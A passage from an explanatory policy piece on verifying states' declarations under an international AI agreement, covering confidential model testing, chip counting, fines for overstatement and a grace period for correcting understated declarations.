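**Confidential testing.** A neutral team could bring secret tasks to a state's own secure building, run them on its model there and publish only whether the model passed. A weak model couldn't pass well-chosen tasks, so this is the best way to check a state that claims a strong model but cites secrecy to avoid proving it. Suppose every state that declares "high" in the 100-state example has to take this test, and that all of the strong states and a tenth of the weak ones pass. About 88% of the states that pass would be strong, compared with 42% of all the states that declared "high". The test does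 little against understatement, because a state can submit its second-best model or make its best one perform badly.

An agreement could let a state count only the chips it has shown to inspectors, so declaring 140,000 chips when it has 100,000 would gain it nothing. A fine could also discourage overstating, but it would have to be large if inspectors rarely checked. If overstating is worth 10 to a state and inspectors catch it one time in five, the fine must exceed 40 to make honesty the better choice.

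Governments may not impose such penalties. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, complains that the US government is usually reluctant to act on opponents' violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The complaint is about violations in general, but governments might feel even less urgency about an overstatement, since a state with fewer chips than it declared looks harmless. Automatic penalties would not require a political decision each time.

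Penalties for understatement need more care, because they can discourage a state from correcting an old lie. Iraq's leaders held back information partly because they expected each admission to bring more punishment. An AI agreement could give every member a year to correct its first declaration without penalty, and require members to keep their chip purchase records and training logs. Inspectors could then check a late confession against records made before the state decided to confess.
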